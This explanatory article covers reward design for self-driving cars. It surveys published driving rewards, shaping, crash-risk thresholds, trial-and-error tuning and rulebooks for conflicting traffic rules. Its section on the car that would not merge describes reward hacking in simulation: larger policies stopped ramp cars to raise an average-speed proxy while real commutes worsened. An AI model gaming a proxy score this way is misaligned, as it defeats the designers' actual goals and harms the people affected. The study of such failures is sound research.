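# Reward design for self-driving cars in city traffic

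## What a reward is and why city driving makes it hard to write

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Companies such as Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Pony.ai carry passengers in these cars, which are called robotaxis. Much of the driving software comes from machine learning. In one branch of machine learning, reinforcement learning, the software tries out actions, mostly in a simulator, and receives a score. Training then makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Engineers call the rule that sets the score a reward function. Reward design means writing that rule so that the behaviour with the highest score is also the behaviour people want from a car.

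City streets make a reward function hard to write. A car in dense traffic meets pedestrians who hesitate, vans parked in the lane and traffic rules that contradict each other, sometimes all on one block. Nearly every manoeuvre makes someone slightly safer or delays someone slightly, and the designer has to assign numerical values to both safety and delay.

### One short drive, scored

In an invented example, a 300-metre trip consists of five ten-second steps. The reward function gives 1 point for every 10 metres of progress and 20 points on arrival. It subtracts 6 points for hard braking and 500 for a collision.

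| Step | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car drives 80 metres | 8 |
| 2 | A pedestrian steps off the kerb; the car covers 40 metres and brakes hard | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| 3 | The car waits while she crosses | 0 |
| 4 | The car drives 90 metres | 9 |
| 5 | The car drives the last 90 metres and arrives | 9 + 20 = 29 |

The rewards over the whole drive add up to 44, and this sum is called the return. The policy is the learned mapping from what the car knows to what it does, and in this example it led the car to brake. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) writes the return of a drive τ as G(τ) = Σ R(s, a, s′), where s is the situation at one step, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], the average return over all the drives the policy might produce.

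Maximizing expected return can favor risking a collision. Suppose a different policy does not brake for the pedestrian. If she jumps clear, the car collects 30 points for distance and 20 for arriving, a return of 50. If the car hits her, the drive ends in step 2 with a return of 8 + 4 − 500 = −488. Driving on has the higher expected return whenever the chance of hitting her is below about 1 in 90, which nobody who set the collision penalty at 500 would have intended. Raising the penalty to 50,000 lowers the threshold to roughly 1 in 8,300, and a larger penalty lowers it further, but some threshold always remains.

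Most training also discounts rewards, multiplying each later reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the trip above is worth 8 − 1.8 + 0 + 6.6 + 19.0, or 31.8. Discounting makes the score depend on when rewards arrive. Without it, a car that stood at the crossing for an hour would still finish with 44; with it, every extra ten seconds reduces the value of all later rewards by a tenth. Knox and colleagues treat the plain sum as the right measure for a trip with a definite end, and note that nearly all the papers they examined use discounting anyway because it helps the learning algorithms. The side effects can be large. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, an event one minute ahead counts for about a quarter of one per cent of its undiscounted value.

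### Where the score enters a driving system

Reinforcement learning uses the reward only during training. The finished policy drives without calculating it, so an engineer who wants to change one of the reward's weights has to train the policy again. A planner instead calculates a cost for possible paths many times a second while driving and picks the path with the lowest cost. A cost is a reward multiplied by −1, so Knox and colleagues apply their criticisms to both.

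A planner can also use a score to choose among trajectories proposed by a learned model. *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025) describes such a system at the robotaxi developer Motional. One model generates a limited set of paths, and a second is trained to rank them using an objective that combines safety, comfort and likeness to human driving. Motional adds reinforcement learning with explicit rewards for safety, comfort and adherence to traffic rules. The value judgements built into different parts of one vehicle's software may therefore be inconsistent.

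Imitation learning does not need a written reward function. Developers record human drivers and train the policy to reproduce what they did. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, argues for this approach with the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. Driving around the puddle means entering the oncoming lane, which a car should normally avoid, but any driver would do it if the view were clear and there were no traffic. It is hard to write a cost function that weighs driving through the water against the risk of using the oncoming lane, but recordings of human driving already contain the answer. Teslarati, a trade news site, quotes Elluswamy calling such choices "mini-trolley problems", which the software learns to resolve from human data.

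The argument has merit, but imitation has its own problems. Hu explains that small errors accumulate until the car is in situations that its training data never contained. Other road users also react to the car. KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate*, which presents the views of Pony.ai's chief technology officer, gives the example of a left turn across traffic, where the oncoming driver may slow down or speed up once the car begins to move. Human driving also includes plenty that nobody wants copied. *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model*, a post on the company's blog, argues that imitation is no longer enough once the aim is to drive well rather than to drive like a person. Tesla, too, selects which recordings to train on, and that selection involves judgements about good driving. Elluswamy himself proposes letting the car drive in a learned simulator for long stretches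 and checking that it hits nothing, which again requires someone to write a score, even if it only counts collisions.

### Four difficulties

Knox and colleagues name four reasons why a reward is hard to write for driving. One is the number of attributes that matter: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside, including pollution. The designer has to measure each of them and merge them into a single number. Even progress is hard to measure. Suppose the reward counts the share of the route that the car has covered. A policy that always stops exactly halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others, though most commuters would rather have the ride cancelled than be left halfway to work. Passenger experience is even harder to measure. Late braking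 can frighten a passenger even when the stop is safe. Surveys would capture some of that, but they depend on biased self-report, and Knox and colleagues suggest that whether the passenger uses the service again might be better evidence.

The designer must also decide whose interests count and how much. Passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and local residents all have a stake. The weights given to their interests differ between manufacturers and regions, and they can differ for the same car in different contexts. For example, a street outside a school needs different weights at 8:30 in the morning than at midnight. A designer can write many reward functions or one that takes the context as an input, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

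Engineers also have no accepted test for which of two reward functions is better. Knox and colleagues found no research that measures how closely a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects. They report that designers train a policy, watch it drive and consider which part of the reward might have caused the behaviour they dislike. But bad driving can come from a bad reward or from a learning algorithm that failed to optimise a good one, and it is hard to tell which by watching the car. Their paper offers eight sanity checks as a start. The question is still open in recent research. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), who combine reinforcement learning with imitation in *RAD*, list "What kind of reward is suitable?" among three core problems.

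The last difficulty is that much of the reward for a drive comes at its end, when the car reaches the destination or fails to, so a learning algorithm struggles to work out which of thousands of earlier actions deserves the credit. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists such sparse rewards among the persistent problems in about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Designers respond with reward shaping, which gives extra points along the way for behaviour they expect to help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Some forms of shaping are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but naive shaping is not, and it can punish good driving. For example, one published reward function penalised lane changes, which Knox and colleagues point out discourages a car from moving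 away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### Why traffic law does not fill the gap

Part of the traffic code is easy to convert into a reward. For example, a program can use a car's position and the state of the light to check whether the car crossed the stop line on red. Other provisions are standards that require judgement, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions. Nevada requires drivers entering a highway to yield until they can proceed with reasonable safety. The rule doesn't specify a safe distance or time gap, so an engineer has to define safety before scoring a car against it.

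Exact rules also cause trouble. Nevada requires drivers to signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and for 300 feet elsewhere. A car that has just joined a street 60 feet before its next turn cannot comply. The state also limits travel in a centre turn lane to 200 feet before a left turn, which on one reading makes the 300-foot signal impossible there. Police officers and other drivers overlook such violations, but a program that subtracts points for every violation penalizes them all. The rules change at state and city borders, and they seldom include a ranking for when two conflict. Special legislation for automated vehicles has not removed the problem. Nevada and Austria, for instance, require these vehicles to follow the ordinary rules of the road.

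An engineer might try to avoid interpretation by giving the car the same penalty a human offender would face. Knox and colleagues see a problem with this because the penalties come in different units. A driver who breaks the law may owe a fine, lose hours to police and courts, or go to jail, and no obvious rate converts lost hours or months in jail into dollars. Those penalties also leave out the harm to other people, and a designer who adds it may count it twice if the reward already penalizes collisions. Counting only the fine would be worse, because the car could then gain more from the time saved by breaking the law than it lost to the fine.

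Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money as one possible remedy. Governments already do this for risks to life. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a figure used to weigh small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a self-driving car on such a measure. It would be harder to put a price on a cyclist's fright, or on the harm done when a street no longer feels safe to cross, than on fuel.

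### Three ways to combine objectives

A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results: R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … The weights determine how much of one objective offsets a given amount of another, whether or not the designer thought about it. In the invented trip, which used a weighted sum, a hard brake cancelled out 60 metres of progress, and a collision cancelled out 5 kilometres. Weighted sums are the usual choice in research, but Knox and colleagues object that the form itself may be wrong. If success means both arriving and not colliding, doing well on one should not make up for failing at the other, as it does in a weighted sum.

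A hard constraint is a requirement that the car must meet regardless of gains on other objectives. The system looks for the highest return only among behaviours that satisfy the constraint, so no amount of saved time can justify running a red light. This method fails when every available action violates some constraint, for example when a blocked lane forces the car to either cross a solid line or obstruct traffic. A designer also cannot require zero risk of collision, because any moving car has some, so someone must choose a maximum acceptable risk.

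A lexicographic order ranks the objectives and lets a lower one count only when all the higher ones tie, just as dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If collision risk ranks above travel time, a manoeuvre with a risk of 1.0 in a million beats one with 1.1 in a million, however long the detour. Measured quantities almost never tie exactly, so objectives below the top one tend not to count in a strict order. Designers can treat small differences as ties, but they must then decide what counts as small. Rulebooks, a formalism from Motional, loosen the order further by allowing rules to share a rank and pairs of rules to remain unranked.

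### What robotaxi companies disclose about training

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop in which the driving model practises in simulation and receives "rewards or penalties" for its actions. In an outer loop, a separate model, the Critic, flags poor driving in recordings from the fleet. The company then generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result before release. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness in turns and comfort in braking. On the road, another layer serves as a backstop by checking each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also describes this layer as AI-based, so it may not be a hard constraint, and outsiders cannot check how strictly it holds.

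Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports Waymo's warning about rivals that rely on a single end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Tesla builds its system this way. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) repeats that it is "very hard to code what humans want" and presents the simulator as a way to "close the reinforcement learning loop", but does not say what the system is rewarded for.

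Pony.ai is more open about relying on reinforcement learning. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes PonyWorld as a complete reinforcement learning system that the company has built since 2020, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the latest version already serves its driverless fleet. Zoox's job notice *Manager, RL Algorithms & Decoder* (2026) mentions both recordings of expert driving and large-scale reinforcement learning, aimed at producing a driver that is "safe, comfortable, and completes the mission". It also refers to a separate Cost Planner team, which suggests that Zoox's system uses a score in more than one place. DEV Community's *Building Machine Learning Infrastructure for Autonomous Vehicles*, an automatically generated summary of a Zoox talk, describes supervised training on tens of thousands of driving hours, followed by reinforcement learning. This summary is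 weak evidence, but it is consistent with the job notice.

None of these companies publishes the reward functions of its deployed vehicles. The public knows some of the objectives but not their weights, such as how heavily a collision is penalised relative to a minute of delay. When a robotaxi blocks a junction or passes a stopped school bus, people outside the company cannot tell from the manoeuvre alone whether the cause was a badly chosen weight, a missed detection or an error in the map.

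## Nineteen published driving rewards put to the test

Researchers who train driving policies in simulators publish their reward functions, so outsiders can check them by hand. Knox and colleagues checked those from 19 papers in a study released as a preprint in 2021 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Thirteen of the papers came from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from venues that specialise in automated driving. All date from 2017 to 2020, so the survey is a historical baseline and provides little evidence about current practice.

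Knox and colleagues arbitrarily picked ten of the papers and reconstructed the whole training problem for each. This took a good deal of correspondence, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end a drive. Nobody can calculate a return without those details. A penalty of 0.1 points per step adds up to 6 points a minute if the car decides once a second, and 60 if it decides ten times a second.

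The survey applies eight sanity checks. Four of them identify definite faults, which occur when a reward gives points for behaviour instead of outcomes without a guarantee that this is harmless, ranks two drives in an order that people would reject, allows more risk than people would accept, or lets a car collect extra points by driving badly. Failing one of the other four is only a warning: an outcome may be missing from the reward, two terms may count the same outcome, the designer may have tuned the reward by trial and error, or the paper may describe the problem incompletely, as nine of the ten papers did.

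### The reward from the 2017 CARLA paper

The paper that introduced the CARLA simulator trained a car with this reward, as Knox and colleagues give it in their appendix:

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Δd is the distance in metres that the car has gained along the shortest route since the last step, and Δv is the change in its speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk and the other lane, respectively. A drive ends when the car reaches the destination, collides, or uses up the time the route would take at 10 km/h.

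A metre of progress is worth one point, so each weight can be read as a distance. A car that is completely wrecked loses 0.00002 points, equivalent to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The sidewalk term penalises the change in the car's overlap with the sidewalk, so a car that mounts the sidewalk loses 2 points, loses nothing more while it drives along it, and gets the 2 points back when it returns to the road.

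Knox and colleagues calculate the return of three drives on a 1 km route. A successful drive scores 1,003 points, with 1,000 for distance and 3 for finishing 60 km/h faster than it started. A car that drives well for 500 metres, then leaves its lane and crashes, scores 501. A car that stays parked scores 0. Presumably everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car to a certain crash, but the crash scores higher. The penalty for a crash would have to exceed 501 points for the parked car to come out ahead.

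This reward still discourages crashing, because a crash ends the drive and the car loses the reward for the remaining distance. But the deterrent weakens as the car nears its destination. With 10 metres to go, a car that crashes loses about 12 points.

Nine of the ten rewards allow the same comparison (collisions appear to be impossible in the tenth paper's task). The returns below are undiscounted estimates, and each row has its own scale, so returns are comparable only within a row.

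| Task and year of the paper | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA paper (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, with imitation (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing video game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving, with a motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
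| Town driving, with traffic lights (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Turn at an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven is for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should hold to real-world safety standards. The crash return for crowd driving is corrected from the appendix's −515.71 to about −2,342, because the reward's formula gives that value and only that value fits the rest of the appendix's calculation.

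### How shaping terms outweigh a collision penalty

The 2020 reward for town driving with a motion planner gives 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision. It also adds a bonus for keeping away from other vehicles, which comes to about 7.5 points a second on an empty road. The car that crashes at the halfway point, after 30 seconds, has collected 225 points by then and loses only 50. The parked car scores far lower, because the reward deducts points for driving below the desired speed until the six-minute time limit runs out.

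The distance bonus is reward shaping, since the outcome people care about is the absence of collisions. Two standard textbooks, by Russell and Norvig and by Sutton and Barto, advise against this and tell designers to reward the outcome they want and let the learner find the method. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers broke this advice and that another two arguably did. Some reward functions gave points for overtaking or for steering straight at all times. One penalized the car for having its turn signal on. Another penalized delay in entering an intersection when the car had the right of way at a stop sign, although a careful driver would wait if a cyclist were about to ride through.

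Designers also have to trade true objectives against each other, such as fuel economy against safety. Knox and colleagues distinguish this from giving extra points for lane position, which can rise while the overall value of the drive falls. If the weights are right, giving up some fuel economy for safety raises that value.

Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping, but only two of them acknowledged it, and none separated the shaping terms from the true reward. Only the racing-game paper discussed harm from shaping. Its cars always tried to stay in the middle of the track, so they did not drive the best line. Most of the eight also judged their trained cars by some measure other than return, which makes it even harder to tell a bad reward from a failure of learning.

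### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some shaping is safe in a precise sense. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, credit the result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a number for each situation that expresses how promising it looks. Each step from situation s to situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

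F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a drive of T steps, these extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a drive ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends on where the drive began, which the policy cannot influence. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

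Suppose there is no discounting and the potential is 100 times the share of the route the car has covered. On a successful 1 km trip, the car earns a tenth of a point per metre, 100 in all, and loses the 100 when the trip ends and the potential drops to zero. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 and loses 50, and the parked car earns nothing, so the extra reward is zero for all three. With an ordinary progress bonus of a tenth of a point per metre, which the car keeps, they would get 100, 50 and 0. A bonus of this kind put the crash above the parked car in the CARLA reward.

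Lane position works the same way. If the potential falls as the car leaves the lane centre, the car loses points when it swerves around a pedestrian and regains them when it returns. Under a naive penalty, the car loses points for every step it spends away from the centre, so it loses more by giving the pedestrian a long, wide berth than a short, tight one.

The extra points still help with learning, because they arrive during the drive. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the algorithm with different estimates of each action's value. Sutton and Barto recommend roughly this way of giving an algorithm knowledge. But potential-based shaping is only guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the designer's original reward, so it will not correct a reward that ranks a crash above a parked car.

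### How many crashes a reward tolerates

The intersection and crowd-driving rewards rank the parked car above the crash, but they may still tolerate far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues use an indifference point. They look for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose that on a 1 km route success scores 100, a crash halfway scores −50 and staying parked scores 0. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. The car then completes one trip for every two that end in a crash. For each crash, it drives 0.5 km on successful trips and 0.5 km on the failed trip, or 1 km in total. Any policy that crashes less than once per kilometre therefore has a higher expected return from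 driving than from staying parked.

For the crowd-driving reward, p is about 0.96, or 25 successful trips per crash. Each trip is 40 metres long, so the car breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. The intersection reward breaks even at 0.11 km per crash.

Knox and colleagues compare these distances with rates of police-reported crashes in the United States. As a very rough lower bound on the safety society accepts, they take the crash risk of drivers aged 16 to 17 and multiply it by 37, the estimated effect of a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as these drunk teenagers would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Under the strictest, the one for crowds, this would be true even of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they do. A kilometre through a crowd is more dangerous than an average kilometre of American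 road, and police reports miss many minor collisions, but neither seems likely to explain a factor of 2,000.

The indifference point shows how much collision risk completed trips can offset under the designer's reward. It does not predict how often a trained car will crash. Fewer crashes still mean a higher return, so the car may learn to keep its crash rate well below the threshold.

A stricter safety standard requires a very large crash penalty. If the car in the 1 km example should drive only when it can average at least 500,000 km per crash (an assumed target), it must complete 499,999.5 trips per crash, each worth 100 points, so a crash must score about −50 million.

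An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a collision penalty of 50 million points, its best option is to stay still, and the algorithm will learn to do that. A car that never moves gathers no experience and never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest two ways to avoid it. Training can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or the collision weight can start small and rise to its true value as the car improves, which is a temporary form of shaping.

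In the 1 km example, a car that crashes once every 10 km would stop driving if a crash scored below −950. Once it manages 1,000 km per crash, it would keep driving unless a crash scored below about −100,000. A fixed penalty small enough to get a beginner driving would therefore be much too lenient later. Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule without testing it. They leave learning from a reward that passes the checks on shaping, ranking and risk to future work.

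Designers also have a numerical reason to keep penalties small. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020), which was not part of the survey, trains a car to get out of a blocked lane in a traffic jam, with gaps of 1 to 6 metres between vehicles. The car earns 1 point for passing the blocked vehicle and loses 1 for a collision. It also earns 0.01 per step for being in its target lane and loses 0.001 for each unit of difference from its desired speed. According to the paper, these weights keep the total in a range that helps the neural network converge.

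Neither paper applies the indifference test to this reward. Ignoring the small terms at each step, waiting scores 0, a successful merge 1 and a collision −1, so p is one half. Under this reward, the car should go whenever it is more likely to merge successfully than to collide. The deduction for low speed lowers this threshold further by making waiting less attractive. The four weights were chosen to suit a neural network, and they imply a collision risk that few passengers would accept.

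### Loopholes, missing outcomes and double counting

A loophole lets the car raise its return through behaviour the designer did not want. The classic example is an agent that moves in circles, collecting the same progress points repeatedly and never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest a test for less obvious cases. The designer takes a recorded drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculates both returns. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

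A reward gives no weight to outcomes it omits, so a car trained on one that counts progress but ignores the passenger's experience may accelerate and brake harshly. Double counting is harder to spot. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the ego vehicle. Deleting either would lose something, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. The designer has to separate out the vehicle damage in the collision penalty and remove it, since the repair penalty already covers it.

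Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect the designers noticed the worst loopholes during testing and adjusted the reward until those disappeared.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. The reward is supposed to define the problem, but these designers adjusted the problem until their algorithm could solve it. A reward tuned this way may also suit only the conditions it was tuned under. For example, designers probably train the final car for longer than the test versions, and nobody has seen how a car trained that long with the reward behaves.

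Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune shaping terms that are separate from the true reward, because those terms are part of the learning method. A designer may also watch a car, realise their original idea of good driving was wrong, and correct the reward to match the new understanding.

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also studied the practice in a simulated task unrelated to cars. A creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

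Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect in most comparisons. A reward that works well in one set-up may therefore fail in another, and a comparison between two algorithms is unfair if the researchers tuned the reward on one of them.

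They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for the same world and train an agent with it. For 53 per cent of them, the best policy under the final reward was not the one the task required, at least for some positions of the food and water. Booth and colleagues also checked 22 participants for overfitting. Fifteen had tried and discarded a reward that did much better than their submitted one with at least one standard algorithm. One participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms, and the submitted reward scored about 1,000.

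Most participants made the same mistake. They ranked the situations from good to bad and gave each a matching number, without considering how the numbers would add up. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points a step.

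The distance bonus in the town-driving reward has the same flaw, although a toy world with four numbers is much simpler than a city street and an hour is little time to design a reward. Being far from other cars is good at any given moment, but nobody seems to have calculated the total bonus for 30 seconds of it.

### The car that would not merge

Trial and error can also miss a loophole because the test policy is too weak to find it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed this with simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp. A learned policy controlled the acceleration of some cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The true objective was a short average commute with little acceleration. For training, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems nearly equivalent.

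Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer, because the cars on the ramp stayed stopped.

Average speed can be misleading because it can rise even when one car is stranded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 25 metres a second, so the average is 25. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 30 and it travels at 0, so the average is 28.5. The average is higher in the second case because each highway driver saves about seven seconds per kilometre, even though the car on the ramp never arrives.

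The cars' behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew. A designer who tuned the reward on a small network would have seen cars merge properly, approved the reward, and found the problem only after training a larger network. Finer control over acceleration, which should have helped, also lowered the true score in the traffic simulations while the training score stayed about the same.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards for their study, four of them for traffic and the others for tasks such as managing an epidemic. Five led to policies that did worse on the true objective as their networks grew. In the traffic simulation, underpenalising lane changes and measuring speed only near the merge both did harm, but underpenalising acceleration did not. It is difficult to tell in advance which wrong weights will lead to bad driving.

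Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that a person had approved. In the merging case with average speed as the reward, their three detectors scored between 53 and 71 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. The researchers did all of this in a simulator and made the rewards faulty on purpose, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

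### Checking and repairing rewards since the survey

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers automated driving, found no comprehensive method for validating a reward apart from the eight checks. It also describes a weakness in the checks, which is that nobody can work out by hand every way a reward might encourage bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. As a first step towards automatic testing, the review proposes software that generates critical traffic situations.

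*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the earlier check on rankings into a metric of how closely the preferences implied by a reward match a person's. The metric compares distributions of drives, so it can cover gambles like those used for the indifference point as well as pairs of single drives. According to the paper, the result is unreliable if people's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

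Reward designers also still use trial and error. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call it the common response when a reward produces bad behaviour, though they base this on the earlier studies and not on a new count. Other researchers are trying to automate the process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several methods in which language models write or revise the reward.

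Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to add to it. Their method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its drives with those of a reference policy, which in the traffic task imitates a few examples of human driving. A judge picks the better drive in each pair. The correction is meant to leave the existing reward unchanged where it already ranks the drives as the judge does, and otherwise mainly lowers the reward for the rejected drive. The method then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

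One test case is the merging task with average speed as the reward. There the repaired reward led to better results than the reference policy, and it matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch. But the preferences came from a formula based on the true objective, not from people, so the experiment shows that the repair works when the preferences match that objective, apart from some random error.

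This 2025 test case has two problems under the survey's checks. The average-speed reward fails the ranking check and leaves out the delay to people on the ramp, but the researchers chose it because of those flaws, so it isn't evidence about ordinary practice. The true objective, as Pan and colleagues describe it, consists of commute time and acceleration, with no term for collisions. That may be adequate for a study of traffic flow, but for a car on a real street it would fail the check for missing outcomes. A repaired reward that matched it perfectly would also leave out collisions.

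## Passing a double-parked vehicle when the rules conflict

A delivery truck stops and blocks its lane on a city street with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A self-driving car behind it can wait, perhaps for twenty minutes, or break a traffic rule by crossing the line. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go around. The designer wants the car to do the same without learning to cross solid lines whenever that saves time.

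*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy, a forerunner of Motional, used to specify how its cars should behave when rules conflict.

### Scoring and ranking the rules

A rule in this method is a function r that gives every outcome x a violation score r(x) of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome is everything that happens, including how everyone else on the street moves. Designers can measure violations however they like, but Censi and colleagues advise them to consider what the car should do once it has to break the rule. Suppose a speed-limit rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. A car that has to speed briefly would have no reason to slow down again. Scoring the time spent above the limit gives it a reason, and multiplying that time by the excess speed also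 discourages going far over. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes as hard as it can.

Unlike hard constraints, the rules in this method don't exclude any outcome in advance, so the car can always look for the least bad option.

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order, which is a ranking that has to be consistent but may be incomplete. If rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must rank at least as high as C. Any two rules may stand one above the other, share a rank, or have no ranking between them. The ranking of the rules then determines a ranking of the outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

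for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

An outcome may score worse on one rule only if it scores better on a more important one. Two outcomes are equivalent only if they have the same score on every rule.

The table applies this to the truck, using invented scores. The car is supposed to stay at least 1 metre from the truck. In the third row, an oncoming van leaves less room, so the car passes 40 centimetres from the truck.

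| Outcome | Collision (impact speed, m/s) | Blocked (1 = yes) | Line (metres across) | Clearance (metres short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass with the opposite lane clear | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Pass through a narrow gap | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Pull out and hit the van | 6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Suppose the collision rule ranks highest, the blockage rule second, and the line and clearance rules below both, with no ranking between them. A wide pass with the lane clear does worse than waiting under the line rule but better under the blockage rule, which ranks higher, so the wide pass is preferred. The narrow pass is also preferred to waiting because it does better under the blockage rule. Hitting the van comes last because it does worst under the collision rule. The two safe passes can't be ranked against each other, because the wide one does worse under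 the line rule, the narrow one does worse under the clearance rule, and they do equally well under the two higher rules.

Censi and colleagues get the same result in their example of a blocked lane, where the car can stop, squeeze past without leaving its lane, or take one of two paths across the lane boundary. They consider the gap in the ranking useful because it lets the implementer decide details that the specification leaves open.

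### Adding detail without undoing earlier priorities

A planner has to choose, so someone must fill the gaps in the ranking. Censi and colleagues allow three operations for this. Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no ranking between them. Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights. Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these operations reverses an existing strict preference between two outcomes.

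In the truck example, the wide pass is the best outcome if clearance ranks above the line, and the narrow pass is best if the order is reversed. Both passes still rank above waiting, because the rulebook already preferred passing to waiting. Censi and colleagues tested the two rankings with the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, in a scene with a stationary vehicle. The planned path stayed within the lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, but crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked first.

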